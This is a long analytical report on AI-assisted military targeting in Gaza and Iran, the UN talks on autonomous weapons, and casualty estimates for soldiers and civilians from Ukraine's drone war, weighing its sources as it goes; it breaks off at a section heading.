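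The IDF, Israel's military, denied the central claims in a statement to the *Guardian*. It called the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it used no artificial intelligence to predict whether a person was a terrorist and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture the head of the unit's data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and showed slides of how it ranked them. Whether analysts examined each target independently is harder to judge, since practice can differ from written rules. RUSI, a British defence institute, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems, though it thinks the evidence suggests that the IDF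 put speed ahead of accuracy.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) tried to use public figures to test the claim that the military checked targets hastily. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would leave each of them less than 17 minutes per target, though he allows that officers may have validated some targets, such as known rocket sites, before the war. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that Elliott gave too much credit to anonymous sources. Both points are fair, but the announced rate of strikes comes from the military itself.

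A careful check can also fail because its data are wrong. Human Rights Watch examined a second tool, which used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Israel had cut the power supply, so many phones would have gone dead while their owners stayed at home, and an occupied block could look empty. Population figures that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, matched a census about ten years old.

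The same officer said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is almost exactly Arkin's point. He then added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Lavender supplied people with names, whereas Arkin's governor could only have stopped them from firing.

### The dead in Gaza

Gaza's health ministry had counted 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians. The Israeli military says that Hamas controls the ministry and that its data are full of errors, as the NZ Herald reported when the count was 45,000. But +972 found that the military had relied almost exclusively on the ministry's figures.

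The total is more likely to be too low than too high. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Jamaluddine and colleagues compared three overlapping lists of the dead, a version of the two-list method described earlier. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had counted 37,877.

The share of civilians is much less certain. In January 2025 the military said it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters, which would mean that about 57 percent of the roughly 47,000 dead were civilians. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed 8,900 fighters by name as dead or probably dead in May, when the ministry's count was about 53,000. That would put the civilian share at 83 percent. This is probably too high, because the database leaves out fighters whom nobody identified, while the military had an interest in reporting a large number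 of dead fighters. If the true share lies between the two and has not changed since, between 43,000 and 62,000 of the 74,812 dead were civilians.

The number of them who died because of a machine-made list is unknown. According to UN figures quoted by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with a policy of bombing men at home, but such a policy would produce the same pattern if officers had compiled the lists by hand.

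### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images and other intelligence and proposes targets. *Newsweek* reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 42 an hour, slightly faster than Israel's announced rate in October 2023. Planners had probably prepared many of these targets before the war, so the rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each.

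One of the targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

President Trump first blamed Iran. In September, Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, reported that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence had all contributed, and that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes these points accurately, but its headline names only AI as the cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software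 was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's language model Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the images were taken before the site became a school, the software would have recommended it because of bad data, a person could have approved it after looking at the same images, and Palantir could truthfully say that its program had worked as designed. A human reviewer can catch such an error only with newer information or the time to look for it, so the staff cuts may matter more than the software. The United States made a similar mistake without any such system in 1999, when planners used outdated maps and five guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade,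 killing three people.

The pace of targeting may distinguish Minab from other mistaken strikes. If the software did in seconds what used to take analysts hours, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, it may also have removed the time in which someone could have noticed the children. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the date of the images and how long each reviewer spent on the target. Members of Congress demanded the findings of its investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

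For the war as a whole, the Human Rights Activists News Agency, an Iranian group based in the United States, had counted 3,636 dead in Iran by 7 April. It listed 1,701 as civilians and 1,221 as soldiers, and could not classify the other 714. Iran's forensic medicine authority gave a similar total of 3,375 that month. Both totals include only recorded deaths and probably omit soldiers whose deaths the government kept secret. By the agency's count, civilians made up between 47 and 66 percent of the dead, depending on how many of the unclassified were civilians. The strike on Minab caused about 9 percent of the known civilian deaths.

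### Three American jets over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March (the evening of 1 March in the United States), Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters taking part in the same war. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the region, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot the jets down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers took the phrase to mean a ground battery like the Patriot.

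A Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down the three American F-15Es. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing three people familiar with the first accounts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites people familiar with the matter. Air Data News notes that the damage, with both tails missing and fire at the rear, fits a missile that came from behind. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* adds that an air-to-air shot would help explain why everyone survived, since fighters' missiles usually have much smaller warheads than those of large ground batteries. The American statement is consistent with this account, because a patrolling fighter is part of a country's air defences. Neither government had confirmed the weapon at the time of the Air Data News report.

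If the fighter account is right, automated targeting played no known part. The pilot of an F/A-18 chooses the target and fires, and only the missile steers itself. The incident then fits Arkin's side of the debate better than the warning about AI systems that New Lines Magazine drew from it, because it shows what people do under pressure while drones are coming in. Investigators would still have to rule out that a faulty transponder or a wrong track on a shared display misled the pilot.

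### Why cases do not add up to a rate

Such cases are usually not enough to show whether automated targeting is more error-prone than people. An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of decisions, and case reports rarely include either number.

The error rate of Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of these engagements were fatal mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each aircraft lost. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that, with some 60 batteries watching, there were millions of occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very rare fault will kill somebody. The share of engagements that were mistakes matters to a commander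 deciding whether to believe an alarm, and the loss rate per sortie matters to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly.

The number of mistakes is just as uncertain. Investigators look at the errors that leave a wrecked allied jet or a hundred dead children. A strike that kills one misidentified man in a ruined house may go unnoticed, and if the army lists him as a militant, it records the strike as a success. Minab is one known error among more than 1,000 targets, but the error rate could be higher than one in a thousand because nobody has checked the rest. If 1 percent of the targets were mistakes, there would have been ten or more errors.

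Even an accurate error rate of 10 percent for Lavender would not show that officers working by hand would have made fewer mistakes, and +972 does not report how often they erred. Case reports also seldom separate the effect of the software from that of the orders given to its users. Experiments can do this by giving people the same decision with and without a machine's advice. On the battlefield, the nearest equivalent would be for an outside body to check a random sample of approved targets, whether or not anyone had complained, against evidence that the software had not used. The Israeli staff who examined several hundred names did something like the sampling step.

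The cases show that a person in the chain is a weak safeguard if he sees only what the software displays, as the Patriot's operators did, or has only 20 seconds to decide. Where old data cause the mistake, a more capable program will not prevent it unless someone also updates the data.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have been debating rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for binding rules. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they wanted to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. In September, the convention's group of experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons.

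According to Jurist, the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference did not open negotiations on a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one.

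The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are reasonable. Drafting an instrument goes further than the experts' previous mandate, from November 2023, which was only to formulate elements of one, but the states that oppose a binding treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

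Neither proposed ban would cover most of the deaths described above. A Patriot in automatic mode selects and engages targets by itself, but it is meant for aircraft and missiles, so a ban on weapons that target people would not apply. Lavender and Maven propose targets and a person then approves the strike, even if the review is brief, so under the usual definitions neither is an autonomous weapon. The ICRC also wants the rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That requirement could cover systems like Lavender and Maven if the drafters specify how much time and independent information a person must have before approving an attack.

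## Soldiers' casualties on the drone front line in Ukraine

Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought the first long war between large armies in which drones cause most of the casualties. No other war offers as much evidence of what cheap precision weapons do to soldiers, but both governments say little about their own losses. Moscow last updated its official figure in September 2022, when it admitted about 6,000 losses (Cole, 2026, *Russia suffers record troop losses in one day*). Ukraine publishes a daily count, but only of Russian losses.

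### Russia's dead

CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.4 million casualties by June, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead. The figure for the dead now looks too low. On 1 November two groups of hackers announced that they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, and gave journalists anonymised records of nearly every death registered in Russia from the start of 2021 to September 2026. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports 490,000 military deaths in these records. Its journalists and those of Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, removed duplicates, which left 11.7 million deaths. They then compared the records with their own list of named dead, the register of inheritance cases, court rulings and Rosstat's published statistics, all of which a forger would have had to match.

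That count leaves out unregistered deaths. An army lists a soldier as missing if it cannot recover his body, and his death may enter the register only when a court declares him dead. According to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024. The two outlets estimated the unregistered deaths with methods that insurers and epidemiologists use for late reports. In simplified form, if the register usually contains half of a month's deaths a year later, a month with 8,000 registered deaths after a year probably had about 16,000. The result, in Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026), was at least 720,000 dead.

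Other journalists used the same leak and got lower totals. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) reports that the outlet iStories estimated 611,000 deaths and Novaya Gazeta Europe 670,000. iStories left out people declared dead by courts, already more than 40,000, so a comparable figure would be above 650,000. Novaya Gazeta Europe projected its total from how quickly deaths were registered in the past, and Meduza objects that this ignores changes in the law that made it easier to declare someone dead. Any such model must assume how quickly the remaining deaths will be registered, so the total is less certain than the 490,000.

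| Source | Russian dead | Up to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and the BBC | 242,747 | August 2026 | Names confirmed one by one |
| CSIS | 400,000–450,000 | June 2026 | Think tank's estimate |
| Senior NATO official | about 500,000 | mid-2026 | Unpublished; NATO members arm Ukraine |
| Mediazona and Meduza | 490,000 | September 2026 | Registered deaths only |
| iStories | 611,000 | September 2026 | Register plus a model, without court declarations |
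| Novaya Gazeta Europe | 670,000 | September 2026 | Register plus a model |
| Meduza | at least 720,000 | September 2026 | Register plus a model |
| President Zelensky | about 700,000 | July 2026 | Warring party |

The named list comes from *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (Basmat, 2026). The NATO figure comes from korabelov.info, a Ukrainian news site, and Zelensky's from Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. If Meduza is right, the named list contains only about a third of the dead. Zelensky had an obvious interest in a high number, but the register later supported his figure more than it supported the lower Western estimates.

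Ukraine's General Staff publishes the only regular series on Russian killed and wounded combined. *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives a running total of 1,643,580. The monthly count rose from 31,710 in January to 46,230 in September, 54,400 in October (Powers, 2026, *Russia suffers record troop losses in October*) and 68,104 in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November*). These are a warring party's figures, and the bulletins do not separate killed from wounded. But a senior NATO official told Bloomberg that Russia had suffered more than 50,000 casualties in September, which is higher than Ukraine's own count, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of Bloomberg's October report.

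### Ukraine's losses and the ratio between the two

Ukraine's losses are harder to estimate because no comparable leak exists. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* (2026) estimates 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian casualties up to December 2025, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. Zelensky said in February 2026 that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died in action, not counting the many missing. That month, the BBC put the dead at 200,000.

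Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* criticised CSIS's January estimates for not explaining the source of their figures for the wounded, who do not appear on any list of names. It also criticised them for not citing UALosses, a database in which anonymous volunteers had recorded 87,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed and 85,900 missing. If half of the missing are dead and the volunteers have found every death, the total is about 130,000, which is within CSIS's range. However, the equivalent Russian list includes only 50 to 60 percent of Russia's dead. If the Ukrainian list recorded 60 percent of the dead, 87,000 names would mean 145,000 dead before counting any of the missing.

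Meduza also objects that the lists contained almost the same number of dead officers on both sides, 6,534 Ukrainians and 6,168 Russians, although CSIS estimated that Russia had two to two and a half times as many casualties as Ukraine. This objection is weaker, because Russia could have lost many more enlisted men for each officer if it sent large numbers of them forward with few officers. Officers make up about 3 percent of the named Russian dead and about 7.5 percent of the named Ukrainian dead, which fits that explanation, but a Ukrainian list that missed many enlisted men would show the same difference.

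In July CSIS raised its estimates for Ukraine and said the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties had probably risen to nearly 8 to 1 in the first half of 2026.

| CSIS estimate | To December 2025 | To June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian casualties | nearly 1.2 million | about 1.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Russian dead | 275,000–325,000 | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000 |
| Ukrainian casualties | 500,000–600,000 | 525,000–625,000 | 25,000 |
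| Ukrainian dead | 100,000–140,000 | 125,000–150,000 | 10,000–25,000 |

The ratio of 8 to 1 (200,000 Russian casualties to 25,000 Ukrainian) is uncertain because the 25,000 is the difference between two ranges that are each 100,000 wide. If Ukraine had suffered 50,000 casualties in those six months, the ratio would be 4 to 1. The NATO official's estimate of about 5,000 Ukrainian casualties in September gives a ratio of 10 to 1, but this is weak confirmation because CSIS also relies on interviews with Western and Ukrainian officials.

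The ratio of deaths over the whole war is less lopsided. Between 611,000 and 720,000 Russian soldiers and between 125,000 and 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers have died, or roughly three to six Russians for each Ukrainian. Even this ratio may be too high, because it compares a nearly complete Russian register with Ukrainian estimates based on incomplete lists.

### The kill zone

The kill zone, which camera drones watch day and night, has widened every year. In DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026), a Ukrainian officer says a tank could stand three kilometres from the front at the start of the war, but has had to stay 10 to 15 kilometres back since 2024. In the 2023 counteroffensive, another soldier fired a heavy machine gun within 1.5 kilometres of Russian positions and drove supplies across open fields. Almost nothing he did then is possible now. Recent estimates of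 the zone's width are 20 kilometres, from a Ukrainian military spokesman in September, and 20 to 40 kilometres, from CSIS.

Tanks and columns of vehicles are easy to spot, so both armies have nearly stopped using them in assaults. Russia sends groups of up to half a dozen men on foot to slip between Ukrainian positions. CSIS notes that this avoids the heavy losses of a massed assault, but drones find many of the men on the way. Successful groups take small pockets of ground. Russian troops needed almost two years to advance the 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, about 70 metres a day, close to the pace of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. In the opening phase of the 2022 invasion, armies moved 3,000 to 7,000 metres a day.

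Russian military bloggers estimated that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. The estimate can be true only of assault troops in the worst sectors. Defenders stay underground, often for weeks or months, in cramped shelters that no vehicle can reach. While hiding, they cannot watch the ground around them, which is one reason small groups of attackers get through.

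Units now have enough drones to send several after one soldier, so spreading out protects soldiers much less than it did in earlier wars.

The same conditions make it hard to evacuate the wounded. In 2023 an armoured vehicle could carry a wounded man about four kilometres to a waiting team, and he reached medics a few hours after being hit. Reaching medics now takes days. According to the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, vehicles cannot get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions, and some men wait more than a month. Soldiers carrying a comrade move slowly and give drone pilots several targets at once. One medic said that Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio traffic and send a swarm of drones when they hear the word "evacuation". He estimated that 80 percent of the soldiers whom timely evacuation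 might have saved had died at the front.

### How much of the toll drones cause

Most estimates attribute between 70 and 95 percent of the damage to drones, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| General Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, February 2026 | Share of "fire damage" at the front | up to 60% |
| Ukrainian figures, September 2026 | Share of Russian personnel losses | about 70% |
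| Ukrainian figures, January to late October 2026 | Share of Russian personnel losses | about 80% |
| Estimates cited by CSIS, July 2026 | Share of Russian casualties | over 90% |
| Medical officer of one Ukrainian battalion, January 2026 | Share of his battalion's injuries | about 90% |
| Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, September 2026 | Share of strikes | 95% |

All of these figures come directly from one of the warring parties, except the estimates cited by CSIS, which may do so too. Fedorov's figure, in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, is a share of strikes, not casualties. If drones made 95 percent of strikes but the other strikes, such as artillery, hit more soldiers on average, drones would cause less than 95 percent of the casualties.

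The method behind the 70 and 80 percent figures is clearer. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, explains that units upload a video of each hit to Delta, the army's combat software, and that Brave1, a government defence-technology body, verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment. In September drones accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian losses, or 71 percent. The General Staff put total Russian losses from January to late October at roughly 370,000, of which the 302,000 attributed to drones are about 80 percent.

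The videos document the count better than most battlefield claims, but they also bias it. Two units can film and claim the same man, and the points give them a reason to do so. A man who looks dead in a video may be alive. The drone figure covers only men killed or severely wounded, while the total may include lighter wounds and prisoners, which would make the drones' share look smaller than it is. Mines and shells usually leave no video, so too few casualties may be credited to them, which would make the drones' share look larger than it is.

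Syrskyi credited drone units with 29,700 Russian losses in January, 94 percent of that month's total. The drone count peaked at almost 34,000 in March and was slightly lower in September, but total losses in September were 46 percent higher than in January. If both series are right, more drone hits do not explain most of the increase. Artillery, glide bombs and mines may have caused it, or the General Staff may have begun to include more losses that nobody filmed.

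### More killed than wounded

Armies have long expected about three wounded for each soldier killed. In July 2026, Paul Heslop of the UN Mine Action Service said that this ratio was reversing in Ukraine and that about three in four people engaged on the battlefield were being killed, but he gave no data (UN News, *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield*). Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that equips the army, made a more detailed calculation from open sources. It found that Russian losses still matched the old ratio in spring 2024, but that 56 percent of Russian casualties were dead by late 2025, according to *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news service.

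| Source | Period | Share of Russian casualties killed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Russian document | January–August 2025 | 35%, or 43% if all the missing are dead |
| Come Back Alive (Ukrainian) | late 2025 | 56% |
| CSIS, by subtraction | first half of 2026 | about 62% |
| Zelensky (warring party) | March 2026 | 62% |
| Senior NATO official | September 2026 | up to 56% |
| Ukrainian commanders (warring party) | September 2026 | up to 70% |
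| Ukrainian drone forces (warring party) | record day, November 2026 | 35% |

Two rows do not fit the reversal. The Russian document described in Euromaidan Press' *Russia now may be losing 50,000 troops a month* (2025) lists 86,744 killed, 33,996 missing and 158,529 wounded, so the wounded still outnumbered the dead. It is the only figure from inside the Russian army, and commanders may have hidden some deaths and disguised others as disappearances. It also covers a period before the late-2025 figure, so the share killed may have kept rising.

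The other exception is the daily record of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, with 281 Russians killed and 520 wounded. These figures probably reflect what the pilots saw at the moment of the strike. For the share killed to reach 60 percent, 200 of the 520 wounded, or nearly two in five, would have had to die later. That is plausible, because evacuation takes days. The low share killed in the videos and the high share in other estimates could therefore both be right, and the difference would roughly measure how many men die for lack of rescue.

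The leaked death register allows another check. Ukraine had counted about 1.55 million Russian casualties by early October. If 720,000 Russians had died by then, the dead made up 46 percent of Russian casualties up to that point. Since the share was probably nearer a quarter in the first two years, it must later have risen well above 46 percent. This calculation combines Ukraine's count of casualties with an independent estimate of deaths, so the share is too high if Ukraine undercounted the wounded. CSIS's 62 percent is less reliable. If CSIS's July figure includes an upward revision of earlier deaths, subtracting the January figure counts those deaths as new.

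Some of the reported change may also come from record-keeping. If commanders send lightly wounded men back to their positions without recording the injury, the recorded share of casualties killed rises even if no more soldiers die. Ukrainian medics and DW's paramedic report fewer wounded arriving, and most who do arrive have light injuries. In 2024, up to 200 a day reached the paramedic's team near Avdiivka. Fewer arrivals can mean that fewer soldiers are hit or that more die before they get there.

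Russia suffered around 31,500 casualties a month in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of them died, there were about 7,900 deaths a month, and if 60 percent died, there were 18,900. Over a year, the difference is about 132,000 deaths for the same number of casualties. If the higher share is right, an estimate that assumes the traditional one in four misses more than half of the deaths. It is less clear that the ratio of killed to wounded has reversed for Ukraine, because almost all the published shares are for Russians. Ukrainian medics describe the same delays, but fewer Ukrainians are crossing open ground when drones find them.

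### Machines in soldiers' places

Machines already do some of soldiers' most dangerous work in Ukraine. Heavy drones carry food, ammunition and medicine to forward positions. Doctors advise wounded soldiers by video link, and some men with amputations survive for weeks that way. Ground robots bring supplies, carry out the wounded and sometimes mount machine guns. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors no more than 12 Ukrainian fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, while drones, sensors, mines and artillery do most of what infantry used to do.

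Losing a robot is much better than losing a stretcher party, but the robots are far from a reliable substitute. A deputy battalion commander in a marine brigade said that they fail to reach the positions four times out of five. At that rate, a unit needs five attempts on average to reach one wounded man, and some missions take a full day. Many units had no robots in early 2026, and Russian drones had begun to hunt the robots and destroy the bridges they use.

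Ukrainian casualties appear to have fallen from an average of about 12,000 a month up to December 2025 to about 4,000 a month in the first half of 2026, according to CSIS's figures. Robots and drones are only one possible reason. Ukraine was mostly defending, and its front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their planned strength, so fewer soldiers were there to be hit. Livingstone describes 200,000 soldiers absent without leave and a shortfall that analysts put at 300,000. Ukraine uses machines partly because it is short of soldiers, and its front line would probably have been thin even without the machines. But without drones, a line that thin might not have held, and replacing the missing infantry would have exposed many more people.

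By CSIS's figures, the two armies together suffered about 38,000 casualties a month in both periods. Ukraine's monthly toll fell by 8,000 and Russia's rose by about as much. The machines, along with other changes, may have shifted casualties from one side to the other without reducing the total. By the NATO official's estimate, the combined figure for September was about 55,000.

### How much autonomy is in use

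Most front-line drones still have a human pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that both armies use drones whose software recognises targets, navigates or steers the last stretch of the flight, but that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. The two deaths near Bakhmut that Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports are consistent with this, since a trial-sized group of ten drones caused them.

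The Hornet, a one-way attack drone from a partnership of Ukrainian and American companies, is the most discussed of the newer weapons. CSIS says it costs about $6,000 and flies up to 150 kilometres. Its software analyses live video, picks out Russian targets, rejects decoys by their shape, texture and heat, and guides the final dive. CSIS calls it autonomous but does not say whether a person approves each attack. The Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) claims that Hornets strike "without human intervention". The same passage describes them as programmed to lock on to targets, which could equally describe a semi-autonomous drone that follows a truck chosen by an operator.

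Software that guides a drone over the last stretch to its target mainly helps against jamming. In an invented example, jamming cuts the link to 50 of 100 piloted drones before impact, and 60 percent of the other 50 hit, which gives 30 hits. If software could guide 40 of the 50 lost drones with the same success, there would be 24 more hits, an increase of 80 percent. CSIS gives no real hit rates with and without the software. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, but they still have a pilot.

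The Hornet's range may matter more for the death toll, because it endangers drivers, mechanics and headquarters staff 100 kilometres behind the line, who were fairly safe in earlier wars. CSIS attributes the rise in the casualty ratio largely to Ukraine's drones, but does not separate the effect of the AI-enabled ones from that of the rest. The opinion article calls autonomous systems the key reason for the 40-kilometre gap between the armies. This is doubtful, because soldiers quoted by DW describe a kill zone of 20 to 25 kilometres in 2025, before the Hornet was in wide use, and attribute it to cheap piloted drones.

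### Drones, assault tactics and the length of the war

Both armies face drones, so if drones were the only cause, the two sides' losses would be much closer. Russia loses more because it keeps sending men across the kill zone. CSIS describes commanders who order small, poorly trained groups forward to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. In *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps attributes the heavy losses around Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, partly to deadlines from Moscow. The corps said an officer with a deadline for taking a village "loses the ability to stop an unsuccessful attack". The corps is fighting these units, so it can see their tactics up close, but it also has an interest in calling them foolish.

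Casualties per square kilometre captured also suggest that attacking under drones need not cause losses as heavy as Russia's. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026), from the American think tank Institute for the Study of War, used Ukraine's count of Russian casualties to calculate that Russia suffered 465 for each square kilometre it seized in August. Ukraine retook around 400 square kilometres in the south between January and mid-March. Even if all 25,000 of its casualties in the first half of the year had occurred in that operation, it would have suffered about 60 per square kilometre. Ukraine's casualty figure could be far too low, and the ground and the defenders differed, but the gap seems too large for these factors to explain fully.

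However, assault tactics do not explain why the wounded die. Russia was already attacking with expendable infantry before 2024, when, by Come Back Alive's estimate, only about 30 percent of its casualties were dead. Drones raised that share by finding wounded men and blocking their rescue. The tactics are also partly a response to drones, since Russia turned to small groups on foot because vehicles could no longer survive. Each cause therefore increases the effect of the other, and the death toll cannot be divided into a percentage for each.

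The length of the war has raised the toll at least as much. If Russia had 700,000 troops in the war zone, its record losses in November came to about 0.3 percent of them a day. Attackers in the Second World War battles that Yigit analysed lost 1.8 percent a day, but he counted only forces in battle, so the comparison makes the current war look safer than it is. Low daily losses have added up because the war has lasted more than 1,700 days. By Ukraine's count, Russia suffered about 449,000 of its 1.66 million casualties in the first eleven months of 2026. A ceasefire at the start of the year would have prevented those 449,000, including about 250,000 deaths if 56 percent were killed.

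Drones probably help to prolong the war, because they favour the defender and stop either army from breaking through. Minefields and trenches also do this, and the First World War became a stalemate without drones. CSIS attributes the decision to continue the war to Putin, who had given no public sign of slowing down.

A higher share of dead could also shorten the war, because wounded soldiers can return to their units. Suppose half of them eventually do. Of 31,500 casualties a month, Russia would then permanently lose about 19,700 if a quarter died and 25,200 if 60 percent died, both below the roughly 27,000 recruits it was finding each month in early 2026. With 60 percent dead, November's 68,104 casualties would mean about 54,000 permanent losses, twice the number of recruits. At that rate, Russia would have to recruit faster, attack less or fight with a shrinking army.

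## Civilians attacked by short-range drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Short-range drones caused about a quarter of all recorded civilian casualties in Ukraine in 2025. In principle, they should be among the safest weapons to use near civilians. Each carries a small charge, such as a grenade or a mortar shell, and its pilot steers it to the target, usually watching live video until impact. But this accuracy has not been enough to protect civilians, many of whom still live within range of the drones that armies use against soldiers at the front.

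### The count in Ukraine

The figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), part of the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The mission counts only cases that its staff have reasonable grounds to believe occurred. For drone attacks, they interview survivors, witnesses, doctors and local officials, visit some of the sites, and check videos and other public material. The mission's "short-range" category covers small remote-controlled drones that fly up to about 30 kilometres from the operator. It classes one-way attack drones such as the Shahed, along with missiles, as long-range weapons.

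| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Killed by all weapons | Injured by all weapons | Short-range drones' share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 16% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 2,514 | 12,142 | 26% |
| February 2026 | 52 | 222 | 188 | 757 | 29% |
| March 2026 | 66 | 369 | 211 | 1,206 | 31% |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 | 274 | 1,763 | 30% |
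| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | 293 | 1,990 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 437 | 2,610 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 87 | 475 | 328 | 2,105 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 372 | 1,981 | 19% |

The annual totals are from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The monthly figures are first counts. Those for February, March, May and October 2026 are from the UN bulletin *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, and the rest are from news reports: UN News' *'Hunted' by drones* (2026) for June, Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) for July and EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). First counts tend to rise as staff verify more cases. OHCHR raised its count of deaths in March from 211 to 216 a month after first publishing it.

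Short-range drones killed 537 civilians and injured 3,283 in the seven months in the table, almost as many as in all of 2025. July was the worst month for short-range drones since the invasion began. Their share of casualties fell in the autumn, partly because long-range weapons and glide bombs were hitting more people. From January to October, all weapons killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218. HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) notes that this is already more deaths than in all of 2025.

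Short-range drones injured 5.7 civilians for each one they killed in 2025. By contrast, more Russian soldiers are killed than wounded according to some recent estimates, mainly Ukrainian ones, although much the same drones are used against soldiers and civilians. If those estimates are right, the difference is probably mostly because wounded civilians are easier to rescue, since ambulances can still reach most streets in a city like Kherson. The mission that records civilian casualties may also count lighter injuries than armies do.

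### The mission's study of drone attacks

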